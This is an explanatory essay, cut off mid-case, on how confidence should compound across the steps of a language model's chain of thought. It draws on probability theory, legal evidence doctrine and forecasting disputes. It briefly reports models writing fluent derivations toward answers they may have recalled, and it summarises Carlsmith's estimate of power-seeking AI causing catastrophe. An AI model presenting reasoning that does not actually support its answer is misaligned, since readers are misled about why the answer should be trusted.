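# How uncertainty should compound across the steps of a model's reasoning

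## What it means to carry confidence through a chain of steps

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Many models write out reasoning before they answer a question. Any step in that reasoning may be mistaken, and later steps depend on earlier ones, so doubt about the first should affect confidence in the last. How much doubt should remain at the end is a question of probability theory, and lawyers, statisticians and philosophers argued about versions of it long before language models existed.

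A model's written reasoning is called its *chain of thought*. In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) describe how a single predictor picks a token (a word or part of one), adds it to the text so far, and then uses the longer text to pick the next token. The model therefore reads its own earlier sentences just as it reads the user's question. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how a reasoning model writes the chain first, until it produces an end-of-thinking marker. The model then bases its answer on both the question and the chain. The text shows doubt only if the model writes it down, so a guess made early in the chain can be treated as fact in later steps.

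A *verifier* is a model or program that judges whether a step or an answer is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, uses the term as another name for a reward model, and separates outcome reward models, which assess a complete solution, from *process reward models*, which score each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that step scores are wanted because checking the final answer, though easy where a checker exists, does not show which step caused a failure. Step scores can measure different things. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method in which a model continues the partial solution many times, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. That share estimates the probability of reaching the right answer from that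 point, or *prefix success probability*, which can be high even when the step is wrong.

### A late notice, and the terms of probability

Suppose a user asks a model whether a notice under a contract was late. The model reasons as follows.

1. The clause allows 30 days.
2. The period began on 1 April.
3. The notice went out on 3 May.
4. So the notice was late.

The model has 95% confidence in each step, given the steps before it. Suppose the model misread the date and the notice actually went out on 13 May. Step 3 is then false, but the answer is still right because both dates fall after the deadline.

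A *probability* here is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone should believe a claim given the available evidence. The notice went out on one particular day, but a claim about that day can still have a probability between 0 and 1, because belief based on evidence can be partial even when the past is settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) reports that those who apply probability to trials usually give this reply to the objection that such a claim can only have probability 0 or 1.

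*Conditional probability* is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. For claims A and B,

p(B given A) = p(A and B) / p(A).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* illustrates this with a die. A roll is high (4, 5 or 6) half the time, but two in three even rolls are high. Likewise, the 95% for step 4 is the conditional probability that the notice was late, supposing that steps 1 to 3 are true. Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives the probability that two claims are both true, p(A) × p(B given A). Multiplying p(A) by p(B) gives the same result only if the claims are *independent*, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change the probability of the other.

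The well-known prosecution of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles ignored this condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mathematician at the trial multiplied assumed frequencies for six features of the couple, including a beard (1 in 10) and a moustache (1 in 4), and reached 1 in 12 million. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Men with beards often have moustaches, and nobody had obtained the frequencies by a reliable method.

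Two claims are *conditionally independent* given a third if, for someone who knows the third, learning one gives no information about the other. For example, a postmark and an entry in the recipient's diary tend to give the same date for when a notice was sent, because both depend on the true date. But if someone already knows the true date, finding an error in the diary gives them no information about whether the postmark is wrong, provided errors in the two have separate causes.

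*Odds* compare the probability of a claim with the probability of its rival, so that 80% against 20% is odds of 4 to 1. A *likelihood ratio* states how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The two combine by a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it.

In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a defendant's blood matches blood found at a crime scene. The true source would certainly match, and an unrelated person would match 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 20. If the probability that the defendant is the source is 1% before considering the match, the match raises it to about 17%. Concluding from the 5% match rate that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source confuses the strength of the evidence with the probability of the conclusion.

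### Three quantities in one chain

The *all-steps probability* is the probability that every step in the chain is correct. In the example, the steps are the 30 days, the start date, the date of the notice and the conclusion, and the misread date alone makes the chain fail. The *answer probability* is the probability that the notice was late, even if some steps are wrong. It includes cases where an error leaves the conclusion correct, such as when the model misread 13 May as 3 May.

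The probability that the answer is correct is always at least the probability that every step is correct, because a chain with no errors ends in a correct answer. Altabaa and colleagues draw the same distinction in their theory of learning, where the risk of a wrong final token is at most the risk of a wrong token anywhere. They count any departure from one reference text as an error, which is far stricter than the standard a lawyer would apply to the four steps above, but the inequality holds under either standard.

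The third quantity is the *weight* of the chain as evidence. It is measured by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the model would produce this chain if the notice was late, divided by the probability that it would do so if the notice was on time. A model that tends to find notices late whatever the file contains would produce much the same chain in either case, so the ratio would be close to 1. A reader who already thought the notice was probably late should be no more confident after reading the chain. The answer probability may then be high even though the chain contributes almost nothing to it. In the blood example, by contrast, the evidence is strong but the claim is still unlikely to be true.

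A model can get most of its steps right and still produce few solutions that are right throughout. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, annotators graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions from three models. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions (under 6%) were right at every step.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, had annotators check whether each step in 437 chains was supported by the documents given to the model. Among the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The team had picked chains on which automatic judges disagreed, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, and an unsupported step may still be true. The result does show that neither an unsupported step nor a wrong answer is a reliable sign of the other.

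Some of these correct answers may depend little on the chain of reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies solutions that jump to a correct answer their reasoning does not support. In one experiment, the researchers had models give only a final answer, without reasoning, and checked whether the correct one was among the top candidates. It was there often enough, especially on problems whose solutions contained such jumps, that they suspect the models had memorized answers from the training data. The model would not necessarily have chosen the correct answer from those candidates, so the test cannot establish how much the chain contributed. But if a model did recall the answer, the fluency of its derivation is poor evidence that the derivation is sound.

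The all-steps and answer probabilities can also move in opposite directions as the reasoning proceeds. Before looking at the file, the model may think there is at most an even chance that the notice was late. The 30-day clause hardly changes that, but the date of 3 May makes lateness very probable. The answer stays the same claim as evidence about it accumulates, while each new step adds another claim that could be wrong. By the theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Conjunction Costs Probability", A and B together are less probable than A alone, unless there is no chance of A being true without B, in which case the two probabilities are equal. With 95% at each step, the all-steps probability falls from 95% after step 1 to about 81% after step 4.

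The theorem applies to shorter and longer lists judged on the same information. If the model rereads the contract and confirms the clause, step 1 becomes more probable, and every list that contains it may too. But given the same information, all four steps together cannot be more probable than the first three.

### Calibration

A model can attach any probability to a step, so we need a way to check those probabilities. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true, so that 80% of the claims it gives 80% are true. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions and can't be judged from a single claim. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes its two usual measures. *Expected calibration error* sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and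 accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Take three models that each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| Confidence given | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
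|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten answers | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% on six answers, all right; 25% on four, one of them right | 0 | 0.075 |

The model in the middle row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Expected calibration error cannot distinguish it from the model below it. The Brier score can, because, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes, it also penalises a failure to make that separation. However, the Brier score combines calibration and separation in one number. Expected calibration error also depends on where the analyst draws the bins.

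ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models, since superseded, and asked for a probability with each answer. Random guessing among four options at a stated 25% earns a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The team stresses that its most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That comparison is thin, since its score and that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. A human volunteer makes the point better, with 70.5% of answers right against Gemini's 82.7% and a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same.

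Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for nine recent model releases, though they offer this as an illustration rather than a full survey.

A calibration figure for a chain of steps is hard to interpret without knowing which event the confidence refers to. In the notice example, a confidence of 81% could match the frequency of flawless chains and still be too low for the answer, since a flawed chain can still reach the right answer. It also matters whether the model stated its confidence in words or an analyst multiplied the probabilities the model assigned to its successive tokens. That product is the probability of writing that exact text, even though the calculation resembles the rule for joint claims. "The notice was late" and "the notice missed the deadline" are equally true, and the model's probability is divided between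 them.

### Steps that are necessarily true or false

Step 4 raises a difficulty that the others do not, because its conclusion is certain given steps 1 to 3. Thirty days from 1 April have run out by 3 May, whether or not the first day counts. The missing 5% therefore cannot represent uncertainty about the contract or the post. The same difficulty arises at every step of a mathematical proof.

Standard probability theory does not allow doubt about what follows from known facts. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Logical Induction*. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Any true mathematical claim follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of a remote digit of π as of that sum. Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of doubt *logical uncertainty*, which thinking alone can reduce, and call doubt about the world *empirical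 uncertainty*.

Under the theory of personal probability, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem and asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the challenge in 1967. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) restates the problem as how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn from mere thinking or computing. Its proposal allows a person's probabilities about mathematics to be inconsistent and uses the degree of inconsistency as a guide.

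The 95% can be read as a frequency over similar steps. Garrabrant and colleagues list matching such frequencies among the marks of good reasoning. For example, a reasoner with no efficient way to find a distant digit of π should give about 10% to the claim that it is a 7, because about a tenth of such claims are true. On this reading, 95% for step 4 means that 95% of the model's comparable date calculations are correct. This makes the figure testable, but it also makes it depend on which calculations count as comparable. The model may be right in 95% of all its date calculations and in 99.9% of those as easy as this one, and the step belongs to both groups.

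On the other reading, the 95% is the belief of a reasoner that has not finished thinking. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops Hacking's version of this reading. The usual argument for the probability axioms is that beliefs which violate them commit a person to bets that lose money in every possible world. Hacking replies by changing which worlds count, and Pettigrew includes every world the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning, even some that are logically impossible. A student filling in a four-row truth table for an unfamiliar formula may reasonably start unsure and grow more confident as each row comes out true, because each row rules out worlds, much as an observation does. Since this permits a great deal of ignorance, Pettigrew adds an account of when a person ought to have thought harder, and requires complete logical knowledge only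 of ideal reasoners with no limits on computation.

*Logical Induction* gives an algorithm for a reasoner of this kind. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true. The prices are acceptable if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Prices that meet this test become consistent in the limit, and they reflect patterns among mathematical claims well before those claims are proved. The paper describes the algorithm as impractical and its guarantees as long-run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task will need.

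A reasoner with limited time will therefore hold some probabilities that break the standard rules. In a 1991 book quoted in *ARCHES*, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald write that such estimates, which the statistician I. J. Good called "dynamic probabilities", cannot obey the axioms. But limited time does not excuse every inconsistency along a chain. Garrabrant and colleagues ask that a reasoner's probabilities respect a logical relation once the reasoner has noticed it, even before it can prove either claim. It is very easy to notice that four correct steps include three correct steps. A model unsure of its calendar arithmetic may reasonably give step 4 a probability of 95%, but it should not give the whole chain a higher probability than the first three steps.

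## The arithmetic of a chain

The figure of about 81% for all four steps in the notice example came from multiplying the four 95% confidences together. The rule for two claims extends to a chain of any length, because steps 1 and 2 can count as a single claim to which the same rule adds step 3, and so on up to step n:

p(all n steps) = p(1) × p(2 given 1) × p(3 given 1 and 2) × … × p(n given steps 1 to n − 1).

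This is the *chain rule*, and it holds however the claims depend on one another, as long as each factor is conditional on all the earlier steps being correct. The 95% figures in the notice example were conditional in this way, so their product is exact.

Often, though, the available figures are separate confidences, each judged without assuming that the other steps are right. Multiplying them is safe only if the steps are independent. Suppose a model takes ten facts from one scanned letter, and the scan is legible 95% of the time. If the model reads everything correctly from a legible scan and nothing correctly from an illegible one, each fact has a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that all ten are right is also 95%. Multiplication would give 60%. Suppose instead that no two of the ten errors ever occur together. Each fact is then wrong in a different 5% of cases, so one of the ten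 is wrong in half of all cases, and the chance that all ten are right is 50%.

If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct, the probability that all ten are correct is between 50% and 95%, however their errors depend on each other. In general, the probability that every step is correct is at most the lowest confidence in any single step. It is at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' error probabilities, or zero if that sum is more than 1.

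Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the limits with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. The lengths stand for the probabilities of two claims, and the overlap when both matches lie lengthwise in the box stands for the probability that both are true. Laid end to end, the matches would measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. They cannot overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match. If the claims are independent, the overlap is 0.72, close to the minimum. Errors in a model's reasoning may well share a cause, such as a misread question, and in that case multiplying the separate confidences underestimates the probability that every step is right.

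### Adams's theorem and two paradoxes

The lower limit also applies to the conclusions of *valid* arguments, which are arguments whose premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. In Edgington's example, a student, John, reads a notice saying that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. He then meets Bright hurrying off to an appointment elsewhere and infers that Dullard will be lecturing. The notice could be wrong and Bright could be lying, so how sure should John be of his conclusion?

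The *uncertainty* of a claim is 1 minus its probability. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. For example, if a valid argument has two premises that are each at least 99% probable, its conclusion is at least 98% probable. The conclusion is true whenever all the premises are true, so it can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, since adding them counts cases where several premises are false more than once.

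The theorem is usually associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams, and Edgington credits him with being the first to recognise its importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces the original proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966.

The probabilities of the premises guarantee a minimum probability for the conclusion only if the inference is valid. Suppose someone thinks it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. They must then think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. If the same figures are about who will beat whom at tennis, they place no limit on Mary's chances against Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary. If a step only makes its conclusion likely, we therefore have to add the step's own uncertainty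 to the sum, by including an extra premise that the inference holds in this case.

Adams and Levine add a partial converse in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. If the premises are consistent and all of them are needed for the conclusion, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as large as the sum of theirs. With twenty premises at 95% each, that sum is 100%, so the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability is zero. If the premises were independent, they would all be true 36% of the time. Adams and Levine avoid assuming independence because it is a claim about the world that needs separate evidence. They call a valid argument "deceptively deductive" if its conclusion is probable only when the premises are assumed to be independent.

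They also describe a way around this problem, which is to draw conclusions that do not depend on every premise. In their example, 629 of 1,000 people interviewed by telephone say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 of them are Democrats depends on all 1,000 reports. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats fails only if 30 or more of the 629 reports are false. If each report has a 1% chance of being false, about six of the 629 will be false on average. The probability that 30 or more are false is then at most 21%, even if the errors are correlated. The weaker conclusion is therefore at least 79% probable, while the theorem gives no lower bound above zero for the exact count.

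Adams and Levine's method weights each premise by how essential it is to the argument. A premise the argument requires has weight 1, one that a single other premise could replace has weight ½, and an irrelevant one has weight 0. Suppose we can conclude that the notice was late if the deadline is right and either the postmark or the recipient's diary gives the right date. The deadline is 5% uncertain, and each of the two records is 10% uncertain. By the plain sum, the conclusion is at most 25% uncertain, but the weighted sum lowers that limit to 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%.

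In the *lottery paradox*, each premise states that a particular ticket will lose. With a million tickets and one winner, each premise is almost certain, yet the conclusion that every ticket will lose is false. The theorem allows this because the million uncertainties of one in a million add up to 1. The conclusion's probability reaches the lower limit because only one ticket can win, so no two premises can be false together. Multiplying the premises' probabilities, as if the tickets were independent, would give about 37% instead of 0.

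In the *preface paradox*, an author believes every statement in a book but also believes, reasonably, that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Both paradoxes are a problem for anyone who treats belief as all or nothing. If believing A and believing B entitles a person to believe "A and B", enough repetitions will lead the author to believe that the whole book is free of error. Edgington replies that belief comes in degrees. Joining two nearly certain claims lowers confidence only slightly, which is why the principle looks sound, but the reductions add up when someone applies it thousands of times.

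### When only the answer matters

The author in the preface paradox is asking about the whole book, so the right probability to use is that of every step being correct. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, points out that people who finish an argument usually assert only its last line. An error in the middle then matters only to the extent that it changes the probability of the conclusion.

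Roush's example is a car mechanic called Terell, who says that a customer needs a new battery. The customer judges that Terell is right about such things 90% of the time, and is 80% confident in that judgement. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. But that is the probability that the customer has judged Terell correctly *and* needs a battery, whereas the customer only wants to know about the battery. The *rule of total probability* adds the other way in which the conclusion could be true:

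p(B) = p(B given A) × p(A) + p(B given not A) × p(not A).

If the customer is wrong about Terell and has nothing else to go on, Roush puts the chance of needing a battery at 50%. The second term is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the probability of the answer is 0.82. This result depends on what the customer knows about Terell's reliability if the 90% rating is wrong. If the customer is sure that the reliability is between 85% and 95% even then, the probability of the answer is between 0.89 and 0.91, which is higher than the customer's confidence in the rating.

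The second term also explains how checking can make a conclusion more probable, even though each check adds another claim that might be wrong. Suppose a painting passes through fifteen handlers on its way to auction, and each is 99% reliable. Multiplication gives an 86% chance that it arrives unaltered. If a buyer brings in an expert who might also be wrong, multiplying by the expert's reliability lowers that figure. By the same reasoning, nobody could become more reliable by double-checking a proof or gathering more evidence. But the product only measures the chance that every link holds, and the expert can still raise the probability that the painting is genuine.

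For an argument that runs from A through B and C to D, Roush adds up the probabilities of four routes to D: one where B and C are both true, two where only one of them is true, and one where both are false. Each further intermediate claim doubles the number of routes. Multiplying probabilities along the chain counts only the route where every claim is true.

The notice example needs only two terms, one for the 81% of cases in which all four steps are right and one for the other 19%. Suppose that when some step is wrong, the notice was late anyway 60% of the time. The answer probability is then

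0.81 + 0.19 × 0.6 ≈ 0.93.

The 60% is an assumption that can't be derived from the four 95% figures. Someone would have to estimate it from the contract and the kinds of mistake the model makes. Without it, we can conclude only that the answer is at least 81% likely to be correct.

### Lewis, Reichenbach and the missing term

Two well-known philosophers left out this second term. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) reconstructs the story from books and letters. One of the two was C. I. Lewis, who held in *Mind and the World Order* (1929) that knowledge of nature is never more than probable, and that every probability must finally rest on something certain. He reasoned that if A is probable because of C, the probability of A is p(A given C) × p(C). If C rests on a further claim that is only probable, and so on without end, the probability of A is an endless product of fractions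 and falls to zero. Since some things are plainly probable, Lewis concluded that the chain must stop at a certainty.

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach wrote to Lewis in 1930, and the two disagreed for more than twenty years. Reichenbach pictured knowledge as "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". Lewis thought that some of the probabilities had to be justified without relying on others for any of them to be justified.

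In 1948 Bertrand Russell published the same argument, apparently without knowing of Lewis's version. The evidence scholar Edmund Morgan also multiplied probabilities along chains of inference at trials. Reichenbach pointed out the missing term to Russell in a letter of March 1949, and Russell admitted the mathematical error within a month. But when Reichenbach raised the point at a symposium in 1951, Lewis replied that he doubted the extra term would help, and he wanted proof that an endless chain of probabilities could settle on a value other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without supplying one.

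Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply it. Let α be the probability that a claim is true if the claim before it is true, and β the probability that it is true if the claim before it is false. Suppose for now that both stay the same along the chain. The rule of total probability then gives

p(next) = α × p(previous) + β × (1 − p(previous)) = β + (α − β) × p(previous).

If the probability settles down, two successive values must be equal. Putting p on both sides gives p = β + (α − β)p, and so

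limit = β / (1 − α + β).

Each step multiplies the distance from this limit by α − β. If a true claim makes the next one more likely, α − β lies between 0 and 1 unless α = 1 and β = 0, so the distance shrinks towards zero. For example, if α = ¾ and β = ⅜, the limit is ⅗, which is the kind of value Lewis had asked for.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg imagine a bacterium called Barbara that may have inherited a trait. She is more likely to have it if her mother did, but can have it even if her mother did not. The probability that every ancestor had the trait shrinks towards zero as the line gets longer, but the probability that Barbara has it does not. A biologist can calculate that probability without knowing anything about the first ancestor.

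The next table sets α at 0.95 and varies β. The chain starts from a claim that is certainly true, except in the third column, where it starts from a false one.

| β | After 10 steps | After 10 steps, false start | After 50 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When β is 0, a false claim can never lead to a true one, so the last claim is true only if every claim is. The recursion then gives the same figure as multiplication. A β of 0.01 makes little difference over ten steps but a lot over fifty. When β is 0.2, the probability hardly falls below 0.8, however long the chain is.

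The third column shows the reason for that stability. When β is 0.2, the last claim has a probability of 0.81 if the first was true and 0.75 if it was false, so the high probability at the tenth step depends very little on whether the first claim was true. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this *fading foundations*. When β is 0.01, the answer is less probable but depends far more on the first claim.

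The result does not require constant α and β. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an example in which both change at every link, and the probability settles at ¾. The exceptions are chains whose links quickly approach perfect equivalence, with α rising to 1 and β falling to 0 faster than 1/n shrinks as the number of links n grows. In these chains, the first claim keeps its influence however long they are.

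### What makes β high or low

β depends largely on the question. If the answer is an exact number, such as the total of a long invoice, an early error almost always makes the later figures wrong, because only a second error that happens to cancel the first can correct them. β is then close to 0, and the answer probability stays close to the all-steps probability. If the question is whether the invoice comes to more than £1,000, many wrong totals still give the right answer, and β may be well above a half.

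A yes-or-no question can still have a low β. Suppose a model tracks whether a light is on while someone presses the switch repeatedly. If the model has the state wrong before a press, it will also have it wrong afterwards unless it makes another mistake. With a 5% error rate per press, α is 0.95 and β is 0.05. The probability of having the right state falls to about 0.67 after ten presses and approaches 0.5, which is no better than guessing. β is high when a conclusion holds across many versions of the earlier claims, as lateness did for both 3 May and 13 May.

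There is also a condition on α, because in a real chain the probability of the next claim may depend on more than the claim just before it. Roche's *A condition for transitivity in high probability* gives an example with playing cards. If a card is between 2 and 6, there is a 60% chance that it is between 4 and 8. If a card is between 4 and 8, there is a 60% chance that it is between 6 and 10. But a card between 2 and 6 has only a 20% chance of being between 6 and 10, because only the 6 is in both ranges. Multiplying the two links gives 36%, and adding the second term raises that to 46%, which is even further from the correct 20%.

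The error comes from forgetting, at the second link, that the card is between 2 and 6. Roche notes that both links can be as close to certainty as anyone likes while the conclusion is almost certainly false. The product of the links is a minimum for the conclusion's probability only if, once the previous claim is known, the starting evidence does not make the next claim less likely. When that condition holds, two links above 90% guarantee a conclusion above 81%. A confidence obtained by showing a judge only the previous line of a solution can be wrong in the same way, and judging each step given everything before it avoids the error.

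### Can Lewis be defended?

Dennis Dieks suggested in 2015 that Lewis may have had in mind only chains in which the second term can properly be ignored. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Lewis never said so, though he had plenty of chances while arguing with Reichenbach. They add that a claim can have support even when the reason offered for it is false, and quote the logician Johan van Benthem, who describes β as a "bonus" the claim receives in that case. Lewis's argument would apply much more narrowly if it were restricted to chains without this bonus.

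Some cases do fall within this narrow range. An invoice total comes close to what Dieks describes, and over ten steps with β at 0.01, Lewis's multiplication is off by only about two percentage points. But Lewis's general conclusion requires β to be exactly zero or to approach zero along the chain, since any fixed β above zero gives a limit above zero.

Mark Pastin instead read Lewis as calculating the all-steps probability, which is the probability that all the claims in the chain are true together. On that reading, the multiplication is correct. Atkinson and Peijnenburg object that the dispute was never about this quantity, just as the question in the Barbara example was not about all her ancestors at once.

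*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* disputes their conclusion, arguing that their examples give no reason to think that an endless series of reasons justifies a belief. Because this objection is about justification, it doesn't affect the calculation, but it draws attention to where the figures come from. The biologist can ignore Barbara's first ancestor only because experiments have already established α and β.

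### Forecasts made by multiplying stages

A dispute about forecasting involves the same arithmetic. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, cited the forecast as an example of what he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*. On Silver's figures, Trump's chance at that point should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

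Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable, but he sees three faults in the method. First, forecasters multiply separate probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones, even though a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than they had supposed. Second, they treat stages as necessary when the outcome could happen another way, which leaves out the second term of the rule of total probability. Third, people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1, so a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

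The last of these faults has nothing to do with the formula, and its effects are large. If ten stages each have a true probability of 99%, all ten will occur about 90% of the time, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage 90% will put the chance of all ten at 35%. Similarly, if a model takes a hundred trivial reasoning steps, each correct 99.99% of the time, the whole is right about 99% of the time, but a verifier that never scores a step above 0.99 would put it at most at about 37%.

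Yudkowsky most harshly criticized an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied a long list of probabilities to judge whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In a reply printed below Yudkowsky's post, Kaufman said that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages going well, and that he had left out alternative routes because one route seemed far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a post on his own site, he accepted that people can misuse the method.

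One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Another doubted that anyone could make some thirty probabilities properly conditional. By Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds at nearly every later stage.

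The opposite mistake is to make an event look likely by listing many ways it might happen and adding up their probabilities, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* observes. Ten ways at 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 65% if they are independent, and can be as low as 10% if they all depend on the same condition.

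Critics have also made the charge against a well-known estimate of the risk from AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six premises to estimate the probability that AI systems that seek power over people will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the uses of power | 65% |
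| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look worth deploying | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

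The product is about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls this figure "much too low".

The general reply to the charge is that the chain rule is a theorem, so a critic has to show which input is wrong. Carlsmith multiplied conditional probabilities, though he may still have underestimated how much each premise should raise the probability of the next. His 80% is for the premise that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. One critic took it to imply a one-in-five chance that nobody would even try to build them, but someone might try without strong incentives.

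The 5% is the probability that all the steps to one kind of catastrophe hold. The chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind must be at least as high, so omitted routes are a problem only for readers who take the 5% to cover more than it does.

Reluctance to give high probabilities is harder to rule out, because four of the six figures lie between 40% and 65%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises would raise the product from 5% to 12%, and Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10% by May 2022. A forecaster can check for this bias by dividing the same event into fewer stages and estimating it again. Consistent probabilities give the same product however many stages there are, so if the product keeps falling as stages are added, at least some of the stage probabilities are too low.

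## How courts treat an inference drawn from another inference

Some American courts limit the number of stages in an argument, although probability theory does not. Under their rule against *inference upon inference*, a jury may infer one fact from the evidence but may not infer a second fact from the first. Some writers on evidence use the term *cascaded inference* for reasoning that goes from the evidence to the conclusion through one or more uncertain claims.

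The usual rationale is that any doubt about the first inference adds to the doubt about the second, and after a few steps a verdict may rest on little more than guesswork.

The Rhode Island Supreme Court decided *Waldman v. Shipyard Marina, Inc.* (1967) on the basis of this rule. In July 1961 the dockmaster of a marina in Providence refuelled a motorboat, took no precautions against fire and tried the starter. The motorboat exploded, and the fire spread to Edmund Waldman's boat. A trial judge awarded Waldman $6,266.50. There was no direct evidence that petrol or fumes had collected in the motorboat. The judge inferred from the refuelling that they had, and then inferred that the starter had ignited them.

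Rhode Island's courts had almost always given no weight to an inference drawn from another inference. In Waldman's case, the state's Supreme Court relaxed the rule, allowing a second inference to count if the first excluded every other reasonable inference from the same facts. Waldman still lost, because refuelling does not by itself show that fumes have collected. The court suggested that evidence of a leaking tank or a spill might have been enough.

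The court tested the first inference against the refuelling alone, although the explosion was also evidence of fumes. Dangerous fumes may be uncommon after refuelling, but they are much more probable if the boat then exploded when the starter was turned. A court that judges each inference only by the facts that came earlier will overlook later evidence that bears on it.

### Wigmore's objection and the Cora Pub fire

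John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence, denied that there could be a rule against basing one inference on another. If there were, he wrote, "hardly a single trial could be adequately prosecuted." In one of his examples, the police find that a murder suspect's gun has been fired. The jury infers that the suspect fired it, and from that infers that the suspect's bullet killed the victim. Courts had long accepted such reasoning without objection.

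The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory then included Florida, relied on this passage in *Cora Pub, Inc. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1980). A Miami restaurant had burned down in May 1975, and the insurer refused to pay because it suspected that the company running the restaurant had started the fire. The trial judge would not let the jury consider arson, and the jury awarded $409,000.

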